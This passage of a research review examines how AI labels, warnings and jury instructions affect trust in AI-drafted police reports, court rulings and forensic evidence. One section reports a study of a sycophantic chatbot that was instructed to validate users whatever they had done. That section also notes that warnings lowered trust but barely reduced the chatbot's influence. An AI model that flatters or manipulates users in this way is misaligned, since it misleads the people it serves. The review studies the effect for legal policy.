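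These results are reasonably consistent. A general caution changes what people think of AI but doesn't help them find the error. The two safeguards in the police-report experiment made people look for errors or gave them something to check the report against.

Body-camera footage may not always be enough to correct a misleading report. In *Believing is Seeing*, an experiment from before AI drafting, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) had participants watch body-camera footage, read an officer's report containing misleading information, or do both. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, the report misled people even when the footage didn't support it. Here too, those who identified with the police relied more on the report. Spearing's participants had the advantage of reading an accurate account the day before. A juror who reads a false report without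 first reading an accurate account may watch the footage with the report's version already in mind.

The participants in the AI experiment are therefore more like the officer than the juror. An officer sees the incident, receives an AI draft, and must check it against memory. If the officer misses an error, it may become part of what the officer sincerely remembers, and the jury will later hear it as eyewitness testimony. An AI label on the report won't help then, because jurors can't tell which part of the officer's memory came from the draft. California's requirement to keep the first draft would at least let a defence lawyer compare it with the officer's account.

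Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the study of supervisors, thinks officers may remember less of an incident if they only review an AI draft, even an accurate one. He argues in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that writing is a form of thinking. This is expert opinion, not a result from an experiment on officers. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, adds that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer telling a defence lawyer, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it".

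Adams suggests that officers first write notes or dictate their own account, let the software turn it into prose, and then edit every sentence. Evidence from Agudo and colleagues gives this some support, because people who judged a case before seeing a faulty AI rating did much better at first than those who saw the rating beforehand. An officer's own notes would also give lawyers an account written without AI.

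## Labels on court decisions made or drafted with AI

The parties and the public read a label on a court's own ruling after the fact-finder has finished. Their trust affects whether they accept the result, appeal it, or take their next dispute to court. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a label that makes rulings seem unfair could make people less willing to comply. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public who read invented cases. One large trial involved working judges but did not measure litigants' views.

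### Human judges and algorithmic judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans see an algorithm's decision as less fair than a human's. In the first experiment, 1,710 adults read about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm, each described as highly competent, always decided against him. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model.

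| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund, in arbitration | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower overall. The gap was about a third of a point for the camera and over half a point for the sentence. Chen and colleagues describe it as consistent across the three cases because it did not differ significantly between them, but with roughly 550 people per case, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

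A second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gap. In two experiments, 1,822 American participants imagined an amicable divorce that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI system would decide. In the second experiment, trust averaged 6.58 out of 9 for the judge and 5.65 for the AI, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap in willingness to submit the case to the court was twice that size, with averages of 8.30 out of 11 for the judge and 5.36 for the AI. Participants preferred the human judge even though they expected the AI to be faster and cheaper.

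American couples can't divorce without a court, so in practice many would have to accept whichever judge they got. The result is more worrying for small claims, which people can drop.

Yalcin and colleagues also varied what made the divorce complicated. Trust in the AI fell when the partner had mental health problems but not when the couple had a mortgage and an inheritance to divide. In the second experiment, both complications lowered trust in the human judge, so the gap in trust between the human and the AI was narrowest when only the finances were complicated. These differences were small compared with the overall preference for a human judge.

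### Hearings and reasoning people can follow

Chen and colleagues also tested what might narrow the gap. Some participants read that John had a hearing before the decision. When the decision-maker was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Separately, some read that the reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone, including John, could work out how much each factor had counted and how a different fact would have changed the result. The others read that the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

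In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and the flowchart by 0.30. Neither raised the human's ratings significantly more than the algorithm's, so people apparently didn't see a hearing before a machine as meaningless. Together, the two improvements were about as large as the gap between human and algorithm, so an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned in a way people could follow seemed about as fair as a human who did neither.

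Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter for disputes that a human now decides without a hearing. But a human who holds a hearing and explains the reasoning is still rated higher than an AI that does the same, because these improvements raise the ratings of both. The researchers also warn that a court could exploit the effect with hearings that never change the outcome, or with explanations that are soothing but untrue. Either would raise trust without improving the decisions.

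Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of people's preference for the human could be explained by particular beliefs. They attributed 29% of the gap to participants' belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27% to the belief that it considered the facts less thoroughly. They attributed 12% to the belief that it understood John's perspective less well and 2% to the belief that he had less chance to be heard.

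These percentages are less certain than the main results. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, thoroughness and the rest, so some may have used the later ratings to justify their fairness rating. The analysis also assumes that nothing else influenced both sets of answers, which nobody can check.

### When the judge shares the work with AI

A court today is more likely to have a human judge who uses AI than an AI judge. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) reports a survey and two experiments on human judges who use AI. Avery borrows the legal scholar Donald Regan's idea that law has a "halo", meaning that people feel some moral pull to follow it, it influences their own moral views, and they learn from it what others consider acceptable.

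*Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes an experiment on court rulings that used a dispute over the permitted uses of a public park. In one version, the court relied only on its own deliberation, and in another, it used AI for legal research. In a third, AI did the research and drafted the opinion, and the court merely approved it. The text of the ruling was the same in every version.

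Participants gave the most authority to the ruling made without AI, less to the one researched with AI, and least to the one that AI drafted. The experiment on statutes produced the same order. The 2026 essay ranks the conditions but doesn't give the size of the gaps, and a statistically significant drop may still be small. Avery also cautions that the studies are few and their samples modest.

The drop when judges used AI only for research is surprising, because the judge still deliberated and wrote the opinion. In the consumer research that Zehnle and colleagues combined, people barely penalized AI when it had only limited autonomy. People may hold courts to a stricter standard, or a brief description of a ruling may make a routine research tool seem more important than it is.

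Avery concluded in a 2025 article that law influenced by AI "is not law as we know it". This claim goes further than the experiments, which measured how people perceive a ruling, not whether they would obey it.

### The Pakistani judges' trial

If AI made rulings worse, lower trust in them would be easy to justify. The best evidence on this comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

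- 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant, with training on how to use it in their work.
- 180 received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before answering. It cited the passages it found so judges could check them. The judges still made every decision and used the assistant mainly for legal research and help with writing.

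Judges who received the tailored training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those who took only the general course sent about 25 more.

Official records count cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. In a district where about 20% of judges had received the assistant and the tailored training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and judges did not report working longer hours. The caseload estimate is less secure than the figures on use because it covers only one year after the training and compares districts rather than the randomly assigned judges directly.

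To measure the quality of rulings, the researchers had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and tailored training, against 42% for the control group. Its choices matched two Pakistani lawyers' assessments 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%), which is some evidence that it wasn't simply favoring the style of AI-assisted prose. The judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, so some may have picked their better work.

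Mehmood and colleagues conclude cautiously that quality did not fall and may have improved. They also found little sign that the assistant increased bias in how judges wrote about women or religion. It's too early to know whether higher courts will overturn more of these rulings, because appeals in Pakistan often take years.

None of the trial's data came from litigants. The steady appeal rate is weak evidence that they accepted the rulings, but they could have objected to the assistant only if they knew about it. The same kind of help that let Pakistani courts resolve more cases lowered a ruling's authority among Avery's participants, but nobody has measured both effects in the same court. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that people might trust algorithmic judges more, relative to human judges, in countries where confidence in the courts is low.

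### What judges say about using AI

A few judges have voluntarily disclosed using AI. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, disclosed in a 2024 opinion that he had consulted ChatGPT, and Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that the opinion went viral. In England, Lord Justice Colin Birss said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. Avery reports that Birss said he already knew the answer and called the tool "jolly useful".

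These are probably the easiest uses to admit, since each judge could present the AI as an aid to a conclusion he had reached or would reach himself. We can learn little from them about judges who use AI without disclosing it, and there may be many. In the Pakistani trial, 55% of the control group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, even though they had no access to JudgeGPT.

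Avery considers the objection that courts already use AI without any visible loss of public trust, and replies that much of this use is hidden from the public. If so, labels would reveal the practice. A judge who doesn't disclose AI use also risks being found out, and people who are found out are trusted less than people who admit to using AI.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, held focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. They studied which tasks judges would hand over to AI, not what judges would tell litigants, but some of the answers bear on disclosure. One judge said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name". On that view a label might seem unnecessary, because the judge already answers for the text. Several Supreme Court judges said they write their judgments themselves and use assistants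 only for research. Judges were more open to AI drafting in the lower courts, which have many more cases.

They also distinguished between kinds of dispute. One of them could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool settling a £500 argument over a used car, but not sending someone to prison or taking away their children. Judges in the lower courts would not let AI establish the facts, because doing so can depend on deciding who is telling the truth.

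### Is the lost trust a mistake?

When a dispute has a correct answer, such as whether a camera lens is smudged, trust in an algorithm should depend on how often it is right. Chen and colleagues told participants that the human and the algorithm were both very good at the task, but participants still considered the algorithm less accurate. If the description was true, they were wrong. Avery's participants likewise gave the same text less authority when it was attributed to AI.

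Chen and colleagues add that the fair comparison is with real human judges, who can also be biased and hard to understand. They quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that researchers can test a program by presenting the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race, but can't reliably test a human judge this way.

Avery sets out the opposing view with the example of a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. An AI might apply the rules perfectly, but a hearing is also meant to give her a person who listens to her, explains how her arguments counted, and takes responsibility for the decision. Some legal scholars add that whoever judges others should be subject to the law too. On this view, proof that the AI is accurate wouldn't address her distrust, because she isn't predicting that it will make mistakes. One of the UK judges similarly said that society might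 insist, as a matter of principle, that a human decide whether to take children from their families, even if AI would decide better.

Distrust can also be a reasonable guess about quality. Avery's participants could not tell that the ruling would have been the same without AI. They knew only that the court had "merely" approved an AI draft, and a judge who does that is less likely to notice a false citation or a neglected argument.

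An AI may also weigh a case differently from a human judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. That may be a virtue in an appeal, but it gives a defendant hoping for mercy a practical reason to want a human judge.

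The arguments for distrust are strongest when AI replaces the judge's own thinking. They are much weaker when it only helps with research, because a person still hears the parties, decides and answers for the result. Doubt would then be justified only if the research made rulings worse. The Pakistani trial found no sign of that, although its assistant came with training and a searchable library of real cases. The mediation results tentatively suggest that most people's distrust is about quality. If so, good evidence of an AI's accuracy could reduce it.

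Human clerks help draft US Supreme Court opinions, and the opinions carry no label saying so. Anyone who accepts a clerk's draft but not an AI's needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a judge can question a clerk, who is also a person subject to the law. Avery's three versions of the park ruling did not include a clerk, so the loss of authority could be a reaction to AI or to any judge who leaves the writing to someone else. A fourth version, in which a clerk researched and drafted the opinion and the court merely approved it, would help to distinguish these explanations.

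## Which framings and instructions match trust to accuracy

Distrust of AI-drafted rulings and evidence is warranted only when they are faulty, so a useful label or instruction has to help people tell sound items from faulty ones, not just lower trust. Many experiments can't measure this because their items were all sound or all faulty.

### "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced"

Altay and Gilardi found that labelling news headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), Altay and Gilardi thought readers took the label to mean that AI had done everything without human supervision.

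If they are right, "AI-assisted" should reduce trust less, because it implies that a person was in charge. The evidence is mixed. Zehnle and colleagues found almost no penalty for AI with limited autonomy, but participants in Sahebi and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to messages that AI had only helped to write. "AI-influenced" is vaguer still. It could describe a report that AI drafted, one whose author read a chatbot's answer first, or one whose author accepted a few grammar suggestions.

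All three phrases describe how somebody produced an item but not whether it is right. A milder phrase may protect trust in good items, but it will protect trust in bad ones too.

Prajod and colleagues tested whether more detailed disclosures help. They analysed data from 34 people from around a research campus, who each read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles had no disclosure. On the other eight, some participants saw one line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The others saw a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, said that a human editor had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

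The one-line disclosure did not lower trust. The paragraph-long disclosure lowered it for lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but not for political ones. Participants said they would subscribe to the outlet after 50% of the sessions without a disclosure, 44% of those with one line and 28% of those with the paragraph (only 10 of 36 decisions). About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version.

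More hopefully, participants checked sources more often when articles carried a disclosure. They could see an article's news source by spending a token from what they believed was a limited supply, and did so for 31% of articles with no disclosure, 42% with one line and 46% with the paragraph. This is close to the careful reading that lawmakers want from AI labels. But when Prajod and colleagues asked why they checked, more participants mentioned interest in the topic (22) than trust (19). None of the articles was false, so the study did not test whether the extra checking would catch errors. The undisclosed articles also always came first, so some participants may have spent more tokens later because they had got used to the system.

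The researchers excluded six more participants because they had missed or skipped the disclosure in at least one session, although everyone was told to read it. Jurors may also skip a long label. Prajod and colleagues mention another study in which an AI label reduced trust less when the article listed its sources. In court, the equivalent would be giving jurors the body-camera footage along with the AI-drafted report.

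### Warnings on an AI that flatters its users

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

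One group saw no banner, while three others saw one above the chat throughout. The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated that warning and added a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

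Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change opinions of an AI without reducing its influence. Their data support this better for making amends than for people's belief that they were in the right. The longer warning lowered that belief by 0.09 standard deviations, which was not significant, and lowered perceived objectivity by a similar 0.11, which was. The confidence interval for the first figure also includes a drop of 0.20, larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect that mattered. The warnings may have had a small influence on that belief, but any effect was too weak to rely on.

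Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't measure whether the banners helped people tell honest advice from flattery. It would have needed a second group who saw the same banners above a chatbot that gave honest advice.

The plain notice might have more effect in court. People using a chatbot presumably already know that it is AI, but a juror reading a police report may not know that AI drafted it. Flattery is an unusual fault because it concerns users' opinions of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it works by making users feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. A fingerprint match doesn't make a juror feel understood, so warnings about it might work better. The benefit may still be limited, since in the deepfake experiments about half of the viewers who accepted that a confession was fake still relied on it.

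### Error rates and proficiency scores

An error rate at least concerns accuracy. In Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, 897 mock jurors read about a convenience store robbery in which a single piece of expert evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The researchers varied three things:

- The evidence was either a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison, a technique new to most jurors.
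- The expert either declared an identification or gave a likelihood ratio.
- The judge's instructions were either generic or included error rates.

Participants convicted far more readily on fingerprint evidence than on a voice comparison. Information about error rates reduced guilty votes in fingerprint cases, with an odds ratio of 0.32. If 60 of every 100 jurors would otherwise have convicted, about 32 would do so after receiving this information. There was no such drop for voice comparison. Garrett and colleagues report that error-rate instructions also did not reduce convictions when the fingerprint expert had given a likelihood ratio, perhaps because the ratio had already made the match seem less certain.

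Information about errors should matter most for a method people already trust. Suppose a juror assumes that fingerprint examiners falsely declare a match once in 10,000 comparisons and voice analysts once in 20, then hears that the rate is once in 20 for both. If neither method misses true matches, the likelihood ratio of a fingerprint match should fall from 10,000 to 20, while that of a voice match should stay at 20. Guilty votes may also have fallen less for the voice evidence because few people voted guilty on it to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

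The same sentence on an AI label could move two jurors in opposite directions. Someone who thinks face-recognition software is infallible should trust a match less after hearing the software's error rate, and someone who thinks AI gets most things wrong should trust it more.

This experiment can't distinguish better judgement from blanket scepticism, because it didn't compare strong and weak versions of the same kind of evidence. Error rates narrowed the gap between jurors' trust in fingerprints and their trust in voice comparison, which is an improvement only if jurors had overestimated the difference between the two methods.

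The fingerprint error rate that jurors hear also has to fit the case. In a brief to the New Jersey Supreme Court, four psychologists describe research in which examiners made errors in 15.9% to 18.1% of comparisons between very similar prints from different people, against less than 1% in another study (Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and colleagues, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025). Algorithms that search large databases make such comparisons more common, because a bigger database is more likely to contain a similar print from someone else. An examiner who never misses a true match but errs on 16% of these comparisons produces a likelihood ratio of about 6, compared with 100 at a 1% error rate. Jurors who hear "less than 1%" about a suspect whom the software found in a database would trust the match far too much.

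A proficiency score is more specific because it measures the examiner who testifies. Mitchell and Garrett gave mock jurors an examiner's results on a proficiency test, and jurors gave less weight to the opinions of examiners who had scored worse. This is good evidence that people can calibrate their trust when they get a relevant number. But it made no difference to jurors whether the examiner's mistakes were false matches or missed matches. It should have, because an examiner who often misses true matches but never declares a false one deserves to be believed when declaring a match.

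### Teaching jurors before the trial

In about four and a half minutes, the Florida International University video on the US Justice Department's guidelines for forensic testimony explains how examiners compare fingerprints, shoe prints and tyre marks, and which claims an expert should not make. *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* (Goldfarb, Evans and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Ledura Watkins, whom a Michigan jury convicted of murder in 1976. The only physical evidence was one hair. The expert testified that he had done thousands of hair analyses and "had never been wrong". Watkins was innocent and spent over 41 years in prison.

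In the team's first experiment, participants who had seen the video gave lower ratings to five statements and to the expert who made them (Goldfarb, Evans and Schreiber, *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*). All five statements were improper, so the video might only have made people suspicious of experts in general.

In *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* (2023), 641 adults eligible for jury service watched a 45-minute mock trial in which the expert either followed guidelines for testimony or broke three of them. Participants who had not seen an informational video rated the two experts about the same. Those who had seen it rated the expert who broke the guidelines lower on credibility, trustworthiness and knowledge, by 0.52 to 0.67 standard deviations. The video did not make them more suspicious of fingerprint-type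 evidence in general. Special jury instructions after the trial had no effect.

Participants did distinguish between experts, but they did so by how the experts talked. An expert can follow every guideline and still match the wrong print. Participants also rated the print evidence the same and returned the same verdicts, so they had learned to recognise a bad witness without giving that witness's evidence less weight.

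The video and the instructions probably had different effects because people who watched the video knew what to listen for while the expert was talking. Jurors instructed at the end of a trial have to remember testimony they heard before they knew what was wrong with it. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the video and the instructions also differed in form. Active error-checking of AI-drafted police reports, one of the safeguards that protected readers' memories, gave people a similar task while reading.

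General lessons about AI may not work as well as the forensic video, which gave viewers specific things to look for. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not stop people relying on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Jurors probably need similarly specific guidance on face recognition or audio enhancement.

### What judges tell jurors about eyewitnesses

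Researchers have studied such instructions longest in the context of eyewitness testimony. Psychologists in that field say that teaching jurors about mistaken identification could have no effect, make them more sceptical of every witness, or increase their sensitivity, meaning their discrimination between accurate and mistaken witnesses. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports that expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995. Sensitivity rose in only two of the eight studies that could measure it.

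Judges' instructions have a similar record. The most common one in the United States, the *Telfaire* instruction, dates from the 1970s and tells jurors to consider factors such as whether the witness had a good view. In 2012 New Jersey adopted a much longer one that explains how memory works and how a police officer can influence a witness. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people who watched a murder trial lasting about 35 minutes.

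In the weak version of the trial, the officer running the photo line-up knew who the suspect was, used only five photographs and praised the witness's choice. In the strong version, the officer didn't know, used eight photographs and warned that the culprit might be absent. The New Jersey instruction covers these points, so jurors who followed it had several ways to judge the identification. The table gives the share who voted guilty in this experiment and in two others that Papailiou and colleagues describe.

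| | Weak identification | Strong identification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, no special instruction | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| Greene, *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
| Papailiou and colleagues, basic instruction | 23% | 26% | 3 points |
| Papailiou and colleagues, New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| Pawlenko and colleagues, standard instructions | About 30% | About 30% | About 0 |
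| Pawlenko and colleagues, 24 teaching slides | 16% | 55% | 39 points |

The *Telfaire* instruction made Greene's jurors worse at telling strong cases from weak ones, because it reduced their trust in a good witness. The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions in both versions of the trial. Students who saw Pawlenko's slides convicted more often on strong evidence and less often on weak evidence, which is the effect an instruction should have.

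The New Jersey result is less certain than it looks because each group had just over 80 people. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 16 points either way, so the instruction could have helped or harmed substantially without the experiment detecting it. But a later study by Bergold and colleagues, which used deliberating juries, also found general scepticism, according to Quigley-McBride and colleagues.

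Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023) later tested shorter instructions in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*. A judge briefly explained why jurors should discount a witness's confidence in court and consider how confident the witness was at the line-up. In the first experiment, with 1,614 people, the instructions lowered guilty votes, but jurors may have become more sceptical of all witnesses. The second, with 2,911 people, varied the witness's confidence at the line-up. Jurors distinguished better between more and less confident witnesses when the judge both gave reasons and directed them to use that initial confidence ("You should consider...").

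In England, *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) compared a detailed "training" direction with a basic one among 411 mock jurors. The detailed direction did more to correct beliefs about memory and to help jurors apply them to the case. Helm argues that a judge who merely states a research finding won't persuade jurors who have their own common-sense ideas about memory. But length alone isn't enough. In *Keep It Simple*, extracts from the New Jersey instruction made people less impressed by a witness's confidence in court, but simple directions from an expert worked better.

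The successful instructions directed jurors to a fact they could find in the case, such as the witness's first statement to the police, and showed them how to use it to tell strong identifications from weak ones. *Telfaire* also listed questions, but didn't teach jurors how to answer them. This difference doesn't fully explain the New Jersey result, since that instruction did teach jurors about line-ups. It may have been too long for jurors to absorb after hearing it once.

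### Proposed instructions on AI evidence

No court appears to have adopted a standard jury instruction on AI evidence. Courts have mostly written guidance for judges. The National Center for State Courts offers American judges bench cards of questions to ask about AI evidence, and the Canadian Judicial Council has published non-binding guidance on fake footage and false claims that real evidence is fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Canadian guidance. Even *Admissible or Not?* (Lonergan and Waterman, 2026), by two Wisconsin judges, one of whom chairs the state's Civil Jury Instruction Committee, recommends disclosure and verification but no instruction for jurors.

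Jurs and DeVito (2024), in *Machines Like Me*, propose that judges remind jurors that AI evidence is "solely one part of the analysis", that its opinions are "only as good as the underlying analytical methodology", and that the jury alone decides whether to accept it. The Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research centre in Montreal, describes a model instruction that a retired judge, William Deino, wrote with Microsoft Copilot, and reports a suggestion that instructions include error rates. The draft note to Rule 707 warns about error and also states that jurors shouldn't presume machine output reliable or unreliable just because a machine produced it.

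No published experiment seems to have tested any of these texts on jurors. The table compares each clause with the nearest thing researchers have tested.

| Proposed clause | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI evidence is only one part of the analysis (Jurs and DeVito) | None close | |
| AI opinions are only as good as their method (Jurs and DeVito) | Whether anyone had tested a forensic method | No effect on judgements of guilt |
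| The jury alone may accept or reject the evidence (Jurs and DeVito) | Standard instructions in the eyewitness experiments | Jurors barely told strong from weak |
| Training data, algorithms and bias can shape the output (Deino) | General warning that deepfakes exist | Less belief in a real confession, and a larger drop for a fake one |
| Weigh reliability, verification and limitations as for other evidence (Deino) | *Telfaire* list of things to consider | No effect or blanket scepticism |
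| Machine output is subject to error (Rule 707 note) | Experts who concede that they could be wrong | Inconsistent |
| The tool's error rate (webinar proposal) | Error rates for fingerprints and voices | Fewer convictions on fingerprints only |

The clause about accepting or rejecting the evidence adds almost nothing, because judges already say this about human experts. Judges who use the Ninth Circuit's *Opinion Evidence, Expert Witness*, a standard instruction for federal courts in the western United States, tell jurors "You may accept it or reject it" and instruct them to consider the reasons for the opinion.

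None of the proposals uses the form that worked for eyewitnesses, a direction with a reason. For a face-recognition match, such an instruction might read: "This program makes more mistakes with blurred photographs, because they contain less detail. You should give the match less weight if the photograph was blurred and more if it was sharp." A judge could give this instruction only if tests of the program supported it. The instruction also needs a cue that jurors can see, which some AI systems may not provide.

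### Would an instruction make jurors too distrustful?

The main objection to these instructions is that jurors will start to doubt reliable evidence. Maura Grossman, the lawyer who raised it at the National Center's webinar, also replied that jurors who get no guidance may start "pulling out magnifying glasses" and testing recordings with their own methods, as Runyon reports.

The eyewitness experiments give the objection some support. If New Jersey's instruction has the same effect in real trials, it prevents about 14 convictions in every 100 cases, whether the identification is weak or strong. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how many weak identifications reach juries. Most of the mock jurors in the error-rate experiment would probably accept it, since they worried more about convicting an innocent person than about freeing a guilty one.

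Leverick, in *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (2016), replies that scholars have misread the experiments and given up on instructions too soon. Leverick argues that instructions can make jurors more sensitive if they are easy to understand, reflect the science, and are given in writing. The later success of reason-based instructions partly supports this argument. Leverick also urges caution in basing legal policy on mock-jury research, which applies to the encouraging results too.

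Another reply is that courts should rely less on instructions. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, would rather bar witnesses from identifying the defendant in court than explain to jurors why such identifications mislead. Quigley-McBride and colleagues likewise call the judge's power to exclude evidence a powerful safeguard, because jurors struggle to disregard what they have heard. For AI, this would mean excluding the output of untested programs, as Rule 707 was meant to do. Exclusion wouldn't help when a tested program is wrong in the case at hand, so jurors would still need some way to notice the error.

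The ranking below starts with the framings that have the best evidence of improving discrimination. The reason-based instruction ranks above the slides because its experiment was about ten times as large and a judge only has to read it aloud. None of the experiments behind the first five rows involved AI.

| Rank | Framing | What the fact-finder learns | Best evidence | Did discrimination improve? |
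|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction with a direction and a reason | Which cue to use, and why | Garrett and colleagues, 2,911 mock jurors, eyewitnesses | Yes |
| 2 | Teaching slides | What makes an identification strong or weak | Pawlenko and colleagues, 293 students | Yes, in verdicts |
| 3 | Short video before the trial | Which expert claims are improper | *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making*, 641 mock jurors | Yes, in ratings of the expert but not in verdicts |
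| 4 | Examiner's proficiency score | How often this examiner errs | Mitchell and Garrett, mock jurors | Partly: trust followed the score but not the type of error |
| 5 | Error rate of the method | How often the method errs in general | Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 897 mock jurors | Can't tell: fewer convictions on fingerprints |
| 6 | Detailed account of the AI's role | Which tasks the AI did and who checked them | Prajod and colleagues, 34 news readers | Can't tell: more source-checking, less trust in some articles |
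| 7 | Warning about a specific fault | How the system tends to mislead | Ibrahim and colleagues, 2,610 chatbot users | Can't tell: lower opinion of the AI, little change in its influence |
| 8 | General caution or list of factors | That this kind of evidence can be wrong | Papailiou and colleagues, 335 mock jurors, eyewitnesses | No: blanket scepticism |
| 9 | "AI-generated" | That AI made the item | Altay and Gilardi, news headlines; the Chinese experiment on social media posts | No: blanket scepticism in the first, and a smaller gap between true and false in the second |
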